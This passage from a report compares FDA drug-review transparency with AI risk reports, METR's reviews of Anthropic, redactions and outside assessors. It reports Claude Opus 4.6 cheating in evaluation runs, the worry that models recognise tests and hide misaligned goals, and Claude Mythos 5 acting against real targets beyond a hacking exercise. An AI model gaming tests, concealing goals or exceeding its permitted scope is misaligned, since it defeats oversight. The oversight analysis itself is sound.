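| Anthropic's current training is relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Sufficient | Sufficient | Agree |
| The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's assessment | Significant issues | Sufficient | Uncertain |
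| The model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out long plans makes ambitious harm very difficult | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |

The columns can differ. METR found significant problems with the argument for the overall conclusion but agreed with the conclusion because it had other evidence. Opus 4.6 had by then been publicly available for weeks without a major incident, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident without that evidence. A news story reporting that "METR agreed with Anthropic" would be accurate but leave out most of what METR found.

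METR was least convinced that the model couldn't hide its goals. Anthropic had relied heavily on simulated scenarios, which METR expected the model could recognise as artificial. METR also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which suggested there might be more. For example, while measuring how long a task each model could complete, METR found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with five for Opus 4.5. The comparison is rough because METR used different software and ways of detecting cheating for the two models.

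The claim about the model's limited abilities rested partly on a staff survey. Anthropic wrote that none of the 16 participants believed Opus 4.6 could be turned into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. According to the model's system card, three had first answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. METR thought the follow-up might have pressured them, and that Anthropic's wording "somewhat overstates the results".

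METR graded this as a minor issue because it was unlikely to change the conclusion about risk. It is more serious as a record-keeping problem. Five people out of 16 had a view that conflicted with the company's conclusion, and the risk report gives the number as zero. They may have misread the question the first time. But when an FDA reviewer changes their mind, the finished review stays in the file, and the later view goes into a new document. Anthropic deserves some credit for giving the original answers in the system card, because nobody outside the company would otherwise have known about them.

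### Objections that disappear

METR dropped some of its objections after Anthropic gave it confidential information, and it labels these "issue resolved by private correspondence". For example, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was much less likely than earlier models to refuse to help with AI safety research. METR objected that this meant little unless Anthropic knew the cause. Anthropic then told METR something about the cause, and METR withdrew the objection. Because the explanation is confidential, readers can't judge it for themselves.

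Private answers can also raise new doubts. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments, on whether the model could complete secret side tasks, was flawed and that the model had probably done worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had undetected errors.

Anthropic revised the report after reading a draft of METR's review. METR then removed two significant issues and six minor ones, but listed each in an appendix. METR published its reviews of both the original and the revised report, and recommends reading the first review. This improves on the pilot, where METR gave only the totals, and is the best substitute so far for the FDA's rule that nobody may alter a finished review.

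The Opus 4.6 report also had an internal critique, and the Alignment Stress-Testing team gave METR a draft of it. A draft that only METR has seen doesn't count as recorded disagreement, so anyone assessing a new risk report should check whether the company has published its internal review or only mentioned it.

### METR's later objections

METR was more critical of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6, or any less capable model, posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. In May, METR concluded that the report's evidence was inadequate to establish this.

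The problem was again a survey of staff, which METR thought had too few participants and too few possible answers. METR also thought that the way Anthropic framed the questions could have influenced the results. METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Finally, METR thought the argument overlooked the important possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could do all of it.

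METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the original report. It agreed because its own tests and the absence of public reports of Opus 4.6 automating a major field suggested that the model wasn't capable enough. Anthropic planned some changes to the report, but METR wrote in its updated *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the conclusion was still inadequately supported.

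The FDA could have refused approval until it got better evidence, but METR could only publish its opinion.

Its next review covered the misalignment section of the August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not that Anthropic's training or safeguards would prevent one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't sure Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and drew only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

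This disagreement matters more for the next model than for the current one. If a model is safe because its developer trained it well, a more capable successor might be safe too, but safety that depends only on a model being weak will not last as models improve. Anthropic had accepted part of the criticism in advance. Its August report lists as a limitation of its case that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which had been one of METR's main objections in March.

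In November METR challenged one of Anthropic's numbers. In the August report, Anthropic had stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used figures from the private report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

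A factor of 1.97 is below 2, so Anthropic's sentence was true of that indicator. But the sentence treated 2 as a firm cutoff when the range of uncertainty extended to both sides of it, and it mattered which side the true value was on. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low as of July 15, but also found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

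On the same day, METR published a separate estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing by October. Most of the METR staff who worked on it judged that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, which implies that some did not share that judgment. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. This describes a divided group of experts more honestly than a single figure would, but a signed minority opinion would be more useful.

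Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not to what it had observed in current models. Anthropic therefore reached the conclusion METR had called plausible, but did not concede METR's point about the models Anthropic had in July.

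METR published all of these reviews after customers already had the models. The two reviews of the August report came out more than two months and nearly three months after it. The reviews could influence the next report or the next model, whereas Massie and Unger had objected while the FDA could still refuse approval.

### OpenAI, Google and the government institutes

OpenAI has also let outsiders assess its models. METR evaluated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before OpenAI released it in November 2025 and published a summary of the risks, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). METR had earlier asked OpenAI to confirm a list of assumptions about GPT-5, much like the one METR later sent to Anthropic. However, OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a critique by its own staff.

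Such a critique could exist. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on severe risks and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. If the group's members disagreed, or the leaders overruled the group, that would be the nearest equivalent to the disputes in an FDA file. OpenAI's system cards may give the group's conclusion, but that alone doesn't show whether its members agreed.

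Google DeepMind's model cards and safety reports don't appear to include any signed internal dissent either. The cards are short and leave little room for it, but the longer safety reports could easily include a page for objections.

UK AISI and CAISI publish their findings under their institutional names. Where their numbers differed in their joint reports of 2024, it was because they used different tests, not because two people reached opposite conclusions about the same evidence. The institutes also declined to make any recommendation about release, the most obvious thing to disagree about. But their staff still have to decide, for example, whether one successful attack in ten is enough to call a model capable of attacking small networks. Neither institute appears to have published a staff member's objection to such a judgment.

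In one case, UK AISI and Anthropic each gave an account of the same event, a UK AISI hacking test in which Claude Mythos 5 acted against real targets. UK AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI published its October analysis on the same day as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Readers can compare the tester's explanation with the developer's, much as they can compare the FDA's analysis of a trial with the sponsor's, but they can't tell from these accounts whether people within either organisation disagreed.

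### Outside critics and inside objectors

Criticism of an AI company's report is easy to find. Mowshowitz complained that nobody outside Anthropic knew what score would have met its biological weapons threshold, and the Midas Project accused OpenAI of ignoring its own risk tiers. Both criticisms are valuable, but the critics had only public documents. A company can reply that the critics would think differently if they had seen the rest of the evidence, and readers can't check whether that's true.

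METR is harder to dismiss because it has seen some of that evidence. It is also outside the company, and Bowman said in his talk that it has no financial relationship with Anthropic. But METR doesn't take part in the decision to release a model, and it depends on the developer for access. Until recently, its terms also let Anthropic block publication of its reviews, though Anthropic didn't block any of those discussed here.

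Ziegler and Hubinger were closer to the position of an FDA reviewer because they worked for the organisation whose argument they were checking and signed their names. But they were reviewing a report on models Anthropic had already released. Their review shows what two well-informed employees thought of the company's reasoning, not whether anyone involved in the release of Opus 4 had argued against it.

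Each of these examples lacks something that Massie's review of aducanumab had. He had the full data, his review was an assigned part of the decision, he finished it before the decision was made, and his managers couldn't rewrite it. His colleagues then had to explain why they disagreed with him. When an AI company writes that "experts raised concerns", a reader can ask who those experts were, what they had seen, whether the company could still change its decision at that point, and how it replied to them.

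Disagreement is sometimes unclear because there is no clear claim to disagree with. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that others could verify or prove false. METR complained that Anthropic never specified how much misbehaviour, or what kind, would have been incompatible with the conclusion of the Opus 4.6 report. FDA reviewers can disagree more clearly because each of them has to address whether the drug works and whether it is safe enough.

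An easy improvement would be for a developer to ask each member of the group that reviews a release to write a paragraph, before the decision, on whether the model meets the company's own threshold. The company could publish these with the system card and black out anything dangerous. People may be less frank if they know their words will be published. FDA reviewers write under the same condition and many still object, but they are civil servants with considerable job security, and an employee of an AI company may feel more exposed.

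### What whistleblower laws can and can't do

Whistleblower protection partly deals with that fear. SB 53 covers employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not punish them for reporting a danger or violation to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken SB 53.

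Large developers must also give these employees a way to report anonymously within the company. The company must give whoever makes a report monthly updates on its response, and must tell its officers and directors about such reports at least once a quarter. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an annual summary of the reports that reach the state, anonymised and combined.

American law protects FDA reviewers and CAISI employees who disclose lawbreaking or a substantial and specific danger to the public, and a comparable British law protects most civil servants. In the EU, people who work for AI companies can report breaches of the AI Act to the AI Office.

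These laws are meant for wrongdoing and danger, and most scientific disagreement involves neither. Suppose an employee thinks a survey of 16 colleagues is too weak to support a rating of "very low". The rating may still be correct, and publishing it may be legal. SB 53 probably wouldn't protect the employee for taking that complaint to the attorney general. Massie's argument about aducanumab was also mostly a scientific disagreement, over how to interpret one positive trial and one negative one. Writing down his opinion was his job at the FDA, so he didn't need to be a whistleblower.

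A protected report does not make the employee's objection public. The attorney general may or may not investigate it, and readers of the annual summary won't learn which model or conclusion the employee objected to. A system card could therefore appear unanimous even though an employee has filed a complaint about it with the government.

The FDA's rules on files work only if managers follow them, so an employee whose manager suppresses a serious warning needs another way to report it. Whistleblower laws provide one, and they also make it a little more likely that a company's silence about dissent reflects real agreement.

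An outside reviewer can help by asking about complaints directly. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had raised a whistleblower complaint about the pilot report or the documents behind it. Anthropic answered that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports that it had broken its safety policy in connection with sabotage risks. METR published the answer. It is only the company's word, but it is specific enough for a former employee to contradict, and under SB 53 a materially false statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk can now be illegal.

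### Verdicts on recorded disagreement

Anthropic's pilot report is the hardest to judge. It falls just short of "present" because readers can see both reviewers' conclusions and objections, but only part of Anthropic's reply. For other risk reports, the verdict depends on whether anyone has published a review that readers can compare with the report.

| Document | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
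| FDA approval package with separate reviews | Present | Named reviewers give their own conclusions, and managers answer objections in writing |
| FDA integrated review | Present for major disputes | The team is supposed to describe meaningful differences, but smaller doubts may not reach the final text |
| Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report | Partial, close to present | Published with an internal and an outside critique, and its authors admit to some remaining disagreement |
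| Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, read with METR's reviews | Partial | METR's objections are detailed, but they came after release and some of Anthropic's answers are private |
| Risk report with no published review | Absent | Readers have only the developer's own argument |
| System card | Usually absent | The Opus 4.6 card is a partial exception because it gives the survey answers that staff later changed |
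| UK AISI or CAISI report | Absent | The institute gives one set of conclusions, with no individual reviewers' opinions |
| SB 53 transparency report, legal minimum | Absent | The developer must summarise its assessments but doesn't have to mention objections |
| Public summary of an EU Model Report, minimum under the code | Absent | Outside evaluators' reports go to the AI Office, and the public summary need not include their criticisms |

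## Checking what has been withheld

Readers can often find out who removed a passage, what reason the publisher gave and whether anyone independent has read the full text. Federal law determines most of this for an FDA review, while for an AI report it depends on the kind of document and sometimes on a private agreement between the developer and an outside assessor.

### What the FDA may black out

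Before the FDA posts a review, its staff redact it, which means they black out text that the law lets them keep secret. In drug reviews they mostly remove three kinds of material:

- trade secrets, such as a formula or a manufacturing process;
- confidential commercial information, which is valuable business data that a company customarily keeps to itself;
- personal data, such as details that could identify a patient in a trial.

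The FDA's definition of a trade secret is fairly narrow. In 1983 Public Citizen's health research group persuaded a federal appeals court that test data on implanted eye lenses were not trade secrets, because the data were not directly related to how companies made the lenses. The data could still count as confidential commercial information. A similar distinction between a model's training method and its score on a hacking test would be useful for AI.

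The sponsor can object to a planned disclosure and can sue to prevent it, but the FDA decides what to release. FOIA requires the agency to show how much it removed and which exemption it relied on, normally at the place where the text is missing. In an approval package, the missing text is usually marked by a box with a code. "(b) (4)" stands for trade secrets and commercial information, and "(b) (6)" for personal privacy.

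Anyone who doubts a redaction can request the missing text under FOIA, appeal within the agency if it refuses, and then sue in federal court. The judge considers the question afresh and may read the unredacted document in private. The agency must prove that the exemption it claims applies, typically with an itemised list of what it withheld and why.

Requesters who sue for withheld records often lose. In 2019 the Supreme Court made it easier to withhold commercial information by ruling that an agency doesn't have to show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. In 2022 the journalist Charles Seife lost his appeal to see redacted parts of the FDA's records on eteplirsen, the drug Ellis Unger had opposed, though the FDA did have to defend its redactions to a judge.

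### Redactions under California and EU rules

SB 53 lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish where necessary to protect their trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the redacted text for five years.

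EU companies may remove material from a public summary to protect their safeguards or commercial information, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* doesn't require them to mark or explain what they removed. The AI Office has the full Model Report, though, and companies must keep detailed documentation of the model, its evaluations and its safeguards for at least 10 years after release.

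| | FDA review | SB 53 document | EU public summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what to remove? | The FDA | The developer | The developer |
| Must the publisher describe the gap? | Yes, with its extent and the legal exemption | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | No |
| Who has the full text? | The FDA | The developer | The developer and the AI Office |
| Can an outsider challenge it? | Yes, in federal court | SB 53 gives the public no way to do so | A request to the Commission for the full report is possible, but it can refuse to protect commercial interests |

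California's rule is better for readers in principle, but it applies only to text that a developer removes from a document. A transparency report needs only summaries, so a developer can leave an awkward detail out of the summary without redacting anything. A developer may therefore withhold more from a system card with no redactions than from one with several.

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) exempts incident reports, internal-use summaries and employees' whistleblower reports from the state's public records law.

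When a company includes an outside evaluator's report in its Model Report, the EU code expects the evaluator to keep control over publishing its own findings. The evaluator's website is therefore worth checking when the company's summary contains little about outside testing.

### METR's four tests for a redaction

METR read the unredacted version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and judged the redactions by four criteria, which it had also used for the 2025 pilot report:

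- Scope: what kind of material did the company remove, and how much?
- Justification: is the publicly stated reason a good one?
- Balance: do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- Materiality: does the missing text bear on any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report?

Ordinary readers can begin to assess scope and justification if the publisher marks where it has withheld material. They can only guess at balance and materiality unless someone who has read the full text tells them.

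The Opus 4.6 report had five redactions, each with a footnote. Anthropic attributed four to "intellectual property protection". METR accepted that label, though it noted that one of the four passages contained commercially sensitive information rather than intellectual property. Anthropic attributed the fifth to public safety, and METR would have added operational security to that label.

On balance, METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have downsides for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk, although it thought Anthropic could publish some information from one of them with little downside. The redacted text did not greatly influence METR's conclusions, so a reader of the public version could follow nearly all of the argument.

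This is a good result for Anthropic, but METR's tests covered only text that Anthropic had written and then removed. METR also received information in private correspondence that never appeared in the report, and it did not review whether Anthropic should have included each item. For example, Anthropic had scanned the model's training tasks for any that rewarded seeking power, and it told METR privately that the scan had failed to run on 4% of them. Staff did a basic check of those tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, which reassured METR. The public knows about the failed scans only because METR mentioned them in its review.

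Anthropic's February 2026 risk report is a clearer case. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any redactions in the section on automated research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the section's argument relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal research tests, monitoring for signs of faster progress and a staff survey. Readers got summaries of the results. METR had seen some of the evidence through other projects, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

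### When most of the evidence is missing

In November 2026, METR published its assessment of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. This time Anthropic redacted METR's report rather than its own. It had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions about risk.

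The four tests give a very different result here:

| Test | Opus 4.6 risk report, March 2026 | Research assessment, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Five passages | Most of the key evidence |
| Justification | Intellectual property and public safety | The information could speed up other AI developers |
| Balance | Disclosure would add little to public understanding of the risk | Disclosure could add a lot, but might also help competitors catch up |
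| Materiality | Little influence on METR's conclusions | Central to METR's conclusions |

The entries for November apply METR's criteria to what it disclosed, and are not grades that METR gave.

METR had kept the right to reveal whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its own findings depended significantly on the missing material. It made good use of that right by including in its report a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the hidden items include key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

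A reader can still check the part of the case that uses benchmark scores, but has to trust METR for the rest. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the project and held about fifteen interviews. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is funded by donations and takes no pay for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

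Some evidence is missing because nobody finished collecting it. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between improving its models and making them safe. Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion, so there was no finding to redact. The public would not know about the abandoned check if METR had left it out of its account.

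Anthropic's reason for the redactions is also difficult to assess. Keeping research methods from competitors protects its business, and may also protect the public if faster AI development is dangerous. The FDA would probably treat such information as commercial, but it doesn't let a sponsor decide what to redact from the agency's review.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, would have liked fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting the report at all. He suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic to see the full version. This has some precedent in drug regulation, where House committees obtained and published internal FDA records on aducanumab. A subpoena would also give the evidence to readers who, unlike METR, do not depend on Anthropic for future access.

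### Who controls an outside assessor's report

METR's terms with AI companies have improved over the past year. Some earlier agreements required it to submit evaluation reports to the company for approval. In its February and March 2026 pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, no company had the right to approve the public report.

The companies still had a lot of influence over the result. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* explains that any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR noted this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. It removed several interesting details without marking the gaps. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant,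 partly, it says, because it needs good relations with the companies. METR is unusually candid about these omissions, but readers can't assume that nothing is missing just because the report has no redaction notice.

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its systems similar to what employees have. Under the terms in its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. METR had done most of the work on its November assessment before Anthropic announced these terms, so that report may not be a fair test of how narrow the redactions will be. But it shows how a company without a veto can still keep most of the evidence from the public.

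OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; METR; Transluce, which examines tests of model behaviour; and Goodfire, which studies how models work internally. Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

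These terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised outside evaluators in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees, though he welcomes the programme and considers the four assessors credible.

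The scope of an assessment can matter more than the right to redact it, because assessors can't report on what they never see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests, what the group expects to publish, and the conditions for its staff. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a broader plan for six people to spend four months studying training, evaluations and internal use. Apollo insisted on the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, a practice it calls "meta-transparency".

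In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained publicly that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the limits could leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users. Outsiders can't yet tell who is right about the agreement, but because they know about the dispute months before Apollo's report is due, they can check whether its findings cover all the areas in the original plan.

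### Material that is secret by design

Readers can look for gaps in a published report, but the classified hacking tests under Executive Order 14409 produce no public report. The threshold for a "covered frontier model" is also classified, so the public would learn very little even from a developer's statement that its model fell below it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside body able to catch mistakes. The federation proposes that independent research centres with government funding and security clearance, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while federal agencies would still make the final decision. The order also gives no public criteria for the "trusted partners" that may receive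 these models early, and the federation wants NIST to publish them.

These centres don't depend on AI developers for money, so they could criticise a company's model freely. They are less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would choose them and already funds several of them. The proposal would still give a second group of experts a chance to find errors, much as METR had with Anthropic's unredacted report, and the centres could publish a short statement on whether they agreed with the NSA's method.

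It is harder to justify keeping the White House's voluntary framework for testing AI models secret. The administration finalised it in August 2026 but does not appear to have published it. So if a developer writes in a system card that it took part in federal testing, readers can't look up what it agreed to, which tests the government could run or whether anyone may publish the results.

FOIA is of limited help because it exempts properly classified records. Judges can review whether an agency classified a record correctly, but they usually defer to the government on national security. A request for an unclassified framework would be more likely to succeed, although other exemptions might apply.

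### How strong is the case for secrecy?

The security argument for withholding evidence is stronger for AI than for most drugs. The FDA mainly keeps a company's manufacturing methods confidential, and evidence that a drug causes bleeding rarely helps anyone injure people. But a transcript proving that an AI model can help make a weapon may include the instructions, and a full description of a jailbreak lets others use it. Publishing test questions can also spoil the test.

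Sharing secrets with more outsiders also has risks, because an evaluator with employee-like access to several AI companies would be an attractive target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public AI models in March, and that attackers probed its systems in May but failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive in either incident, but it treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

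Anthropic argues that outside evaluators can resolve this conflict by studying the confidential information and publishing their evidence and reasoned conclusions. Cotra is more doubtful, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment, and that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for an auditor to just check compliance. Readers could trust evaluators to apply a settled method, as investors trust an accountant, but without such a method, other experts need to examine the evaluators' reasoning above all.

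Cotra has the better argument on evidence about how risky a model is, because withholding that evidence also prevents other researchers from improving the tests. Anthropic has a strong case for withholding jailbreaks, weapons details and some research methods. But even with this material, a publisher can usually disclose that something is missing, what it concerns and whether the conclusion depends on it. METR did this in November despite heavy redactions.

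### Verdicts on accounted-for redactions

A "present" in this table doesn't mean that the gaps are small.

| Document | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| FDA approval package | Present | The FDA marks each gap with a legal exemption and may have to defend it in court |
| Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 | Present | Each of the five redactions has a footnote, and METR checked them against the full text |
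| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, automated research section | Partial | Readers know that internal evidence exists but get only summaries of it |
| METR's November 2026 research assessment | Partial, close to present | METR lists the important evidence it had to leave out, but can describe some of it only vaguely |
| System card | Partial at best | A developer may mention what it withheld, but readers can't detect most omissions |
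| UK AISI or CAISI report | Partial | The 2024 Sonnet report discloses that UK AISI withheld its biology findings, but the Kimi K3 paper doesn't explain why the American models have no names |
| SB 53 transparency report, legal minimum | Partial | The developer must describe redactions but can leave details out of a summary without doing so |
| Public summary of an EU Model Report, minimum under the code | Absent | The company doesn't have to mark or explain what it removed |
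| Classified tests under Executive Order 14409 | Absent | The order makes no provision for a public report |

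## Looking for open expert hearings

When a publisher withholds evidence, readers can still learn a lot by watching independent experts question the people who have it. The FDA arranges such hearings for some drugs through its advisory committees. No AI model appears to have had a comparable hearing before its release, and the FDA now holds far fewer than it did in the early 2010s.

### A day with the FDA's cancer committee

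On April 30, 2026, the FDA's cancer drugs committee met to consider two applications from AstraZeneca. The morning session was about camizestrant, a breast cancer drug. AstraZeneca wanted doctors to give it to patients as soon as a test found a particular mutation, before scans showed the cancer had grown.

The FDA announced the meeting 52 days ahead in *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee; Notice of Meeting* (2026). Anyone could comment in writing, and comments that arrived by April 16 went to the committee. People who wanted to speak had to apply by April 8, and the FDA could hold a lottery if too many applied. If the agency gives less than 15 days' notice of a meeting, it has to explain why, according to CustomsMobile's copy of the regulation.

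Before each meeting, committee members disclose their financial interests and any relationships that might make them look biased. FDA staff then exclude any member with a conflict unless they decide that the committee needs that person's expertise. If they waive a financial conflict, the agency must publish the interest and the reason for the waiver at least 15 days before the meeting.

*FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 17 meetings of the committees that review opioids, for which the FDA had sent 496 invitations. Members sat out 15 times because of conflicts, and the agency granted one waiver, to a member with $25,000 to $50,000 of stock in two competing companies. The FDA also let members with an apparent bias take part seven times, and ethics rules generally stop it from disclosing those cases. GAO criticised the FDA for still not publishing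 how it decides what counts as a financial conflict, more than 13 years after Congress told it to.

The FDA and the sponsor each write a briefing document for the committee. Under the FDA's *Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008), the agency aims to post both at the same time, at least two full business days before the meeting. Committee members get the complete text, but the public version omits the confidential parts. The FDA normally publishes summaries of the safety and effectiveness data but withholds raw data and manufacturing details. Ulrich and Lurie point out that large amounts of data on an unapproved drug seldom become public otherwise.

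FDA's *Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee (ODAC) Agenda* (2026) gives the timetable for the camizestrant session:

| Time | Item | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | Introductions, conflict-of-interest statement, FDA's opening remarks | 25 minutes |
| 8:25 | Members of the public speak | 30 minutes |
| 8:55 | AstraZeneca presents | 45 minutes |
| 9:40 | An FDA reviewer presents | 45 minutes |
| 10:35 | Committee members ask clarifying questions | 25 minutes |
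| 11:00 | Discussion and vote | 60 minutes |

The public speakers therefore spoke before hearing either presentation, though they could have read the briefing documents. They also aren't always independent. The FDA encourages them to disclose financial interests but doesn't require it. At the opioid meetings, speakers made a disclosure in 109 of 137 presentations, and some said the drug company had paid for their travel.

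Members vote at the same time so that no one's vote sways another's. Someone then reads each member's name and vote into the record, and members may explain their votes. FDA's *Voting Procedures for Advisory Committee Meetings* (2008) rules out secret ballots because the public should be able to see which expert holds each opinion.

The committee voted six to three that AstraZeneca had not shown a meaningful benefit from camizestrant. According to FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee Meeting* (2026), the majority thought the trial hadn't answered the central question of whether treating patients as soon as the mutation appears is better than waiting for the cancer to progress. The minority thought delaying progression was valuable because it could postpone chemotherapy. In the afternoon, the committee voted seven to one for a new use of Truqap, a prostate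 cancer treatment. One member abstained, citing a statistically significant benefit but also doubts about monitoring patients' safety in ordinary practice.

Six of the nine people who voted on camizestrant were temporary members appointed for the meeting, including a patient representative. The FDA approved the minutes within four weeks and also publishes a word-for-word transcript, which runs to almost 200 pages for the morning session alone. A member who disagrees with the majority may file a separate report, according to eCFR's *Meetings of an advisory committee*.

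### How often the FDA follows the vote

The FDA doesn't have to follow a committee's advice, but it usually does. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023) covers 409 drug meetings held from 2010 to 2021. The agency's action eventually matched the vote in 262 of the 298 cases where the two could be compared, or 88%.

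The FDA followed its advisers' positive votes on new drugs more often than their negative ones. It had approved 142 of the 147 drugs that received a positive vote (97%) and 20 of the 60 that received a negative one (33%). The median time from vote to approval was 74 days after a positive vote and 700 days after a negative one, so the FDA probably approved some of those 20 drugs on better data than its advisers had seen. A year after the vote, it had not approved 88% of the drugs that received a negative vote.

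High agreement doesn't prove that the committees influence the FDA. As Daval and colleagues note, advisers may be good at predicting what the agency was already going to do, or the agency may set up a meeting to favour the answer it wants. The wording of the voting questions also varied a lot, which could affect the results.

### Fewer hearings, then a partial return

The number of advisory committee meetings on drugs fell from 50 in 2012 to 18 in 2021. Craven (2022) reported in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee first fell from 59% to 6% in about a decade. Even before the latest cuts, most new drugs reached the market without a hearing. When the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient without consulting a committee, federal law requires it to summarise its reasons for not doing so in its letter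 to the sponsor, which readers can look for in the approval package.

The decline got steeper in 2025, when the FDA held 14 advisory committee meetings on all subjects, down from 38 in 2024 (Lawrence 2026, *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*). The government had fired most of the staff who knew how to run the meetings. In September 2025 George Tidmarsh, then head of the FDA's drug centre, said the agency "would like to get away" from panels that vote on individual drugs, which he considered unnecessary (KFF Health News, *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*). After July 2025, no committee considered a drug application for nine months.

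The FDA also seemed to follow its advisers less often in 2025. The investment bank Jefferies found that the agency went against three of seven committee votes that year (43%), compared with 16% from 2020 to 2024, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. With only seven votes, three or more disagreements would happen about 9% of the time even if the true rate had stayed at 16%.

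The April 2026 meeting ended the gap. In BioSpace's *FDA’s end to 9-month adcomm drought a ‘narrow restart’*, one consultant warned that a single day of hearings was not yet a lasting change. But more followed:

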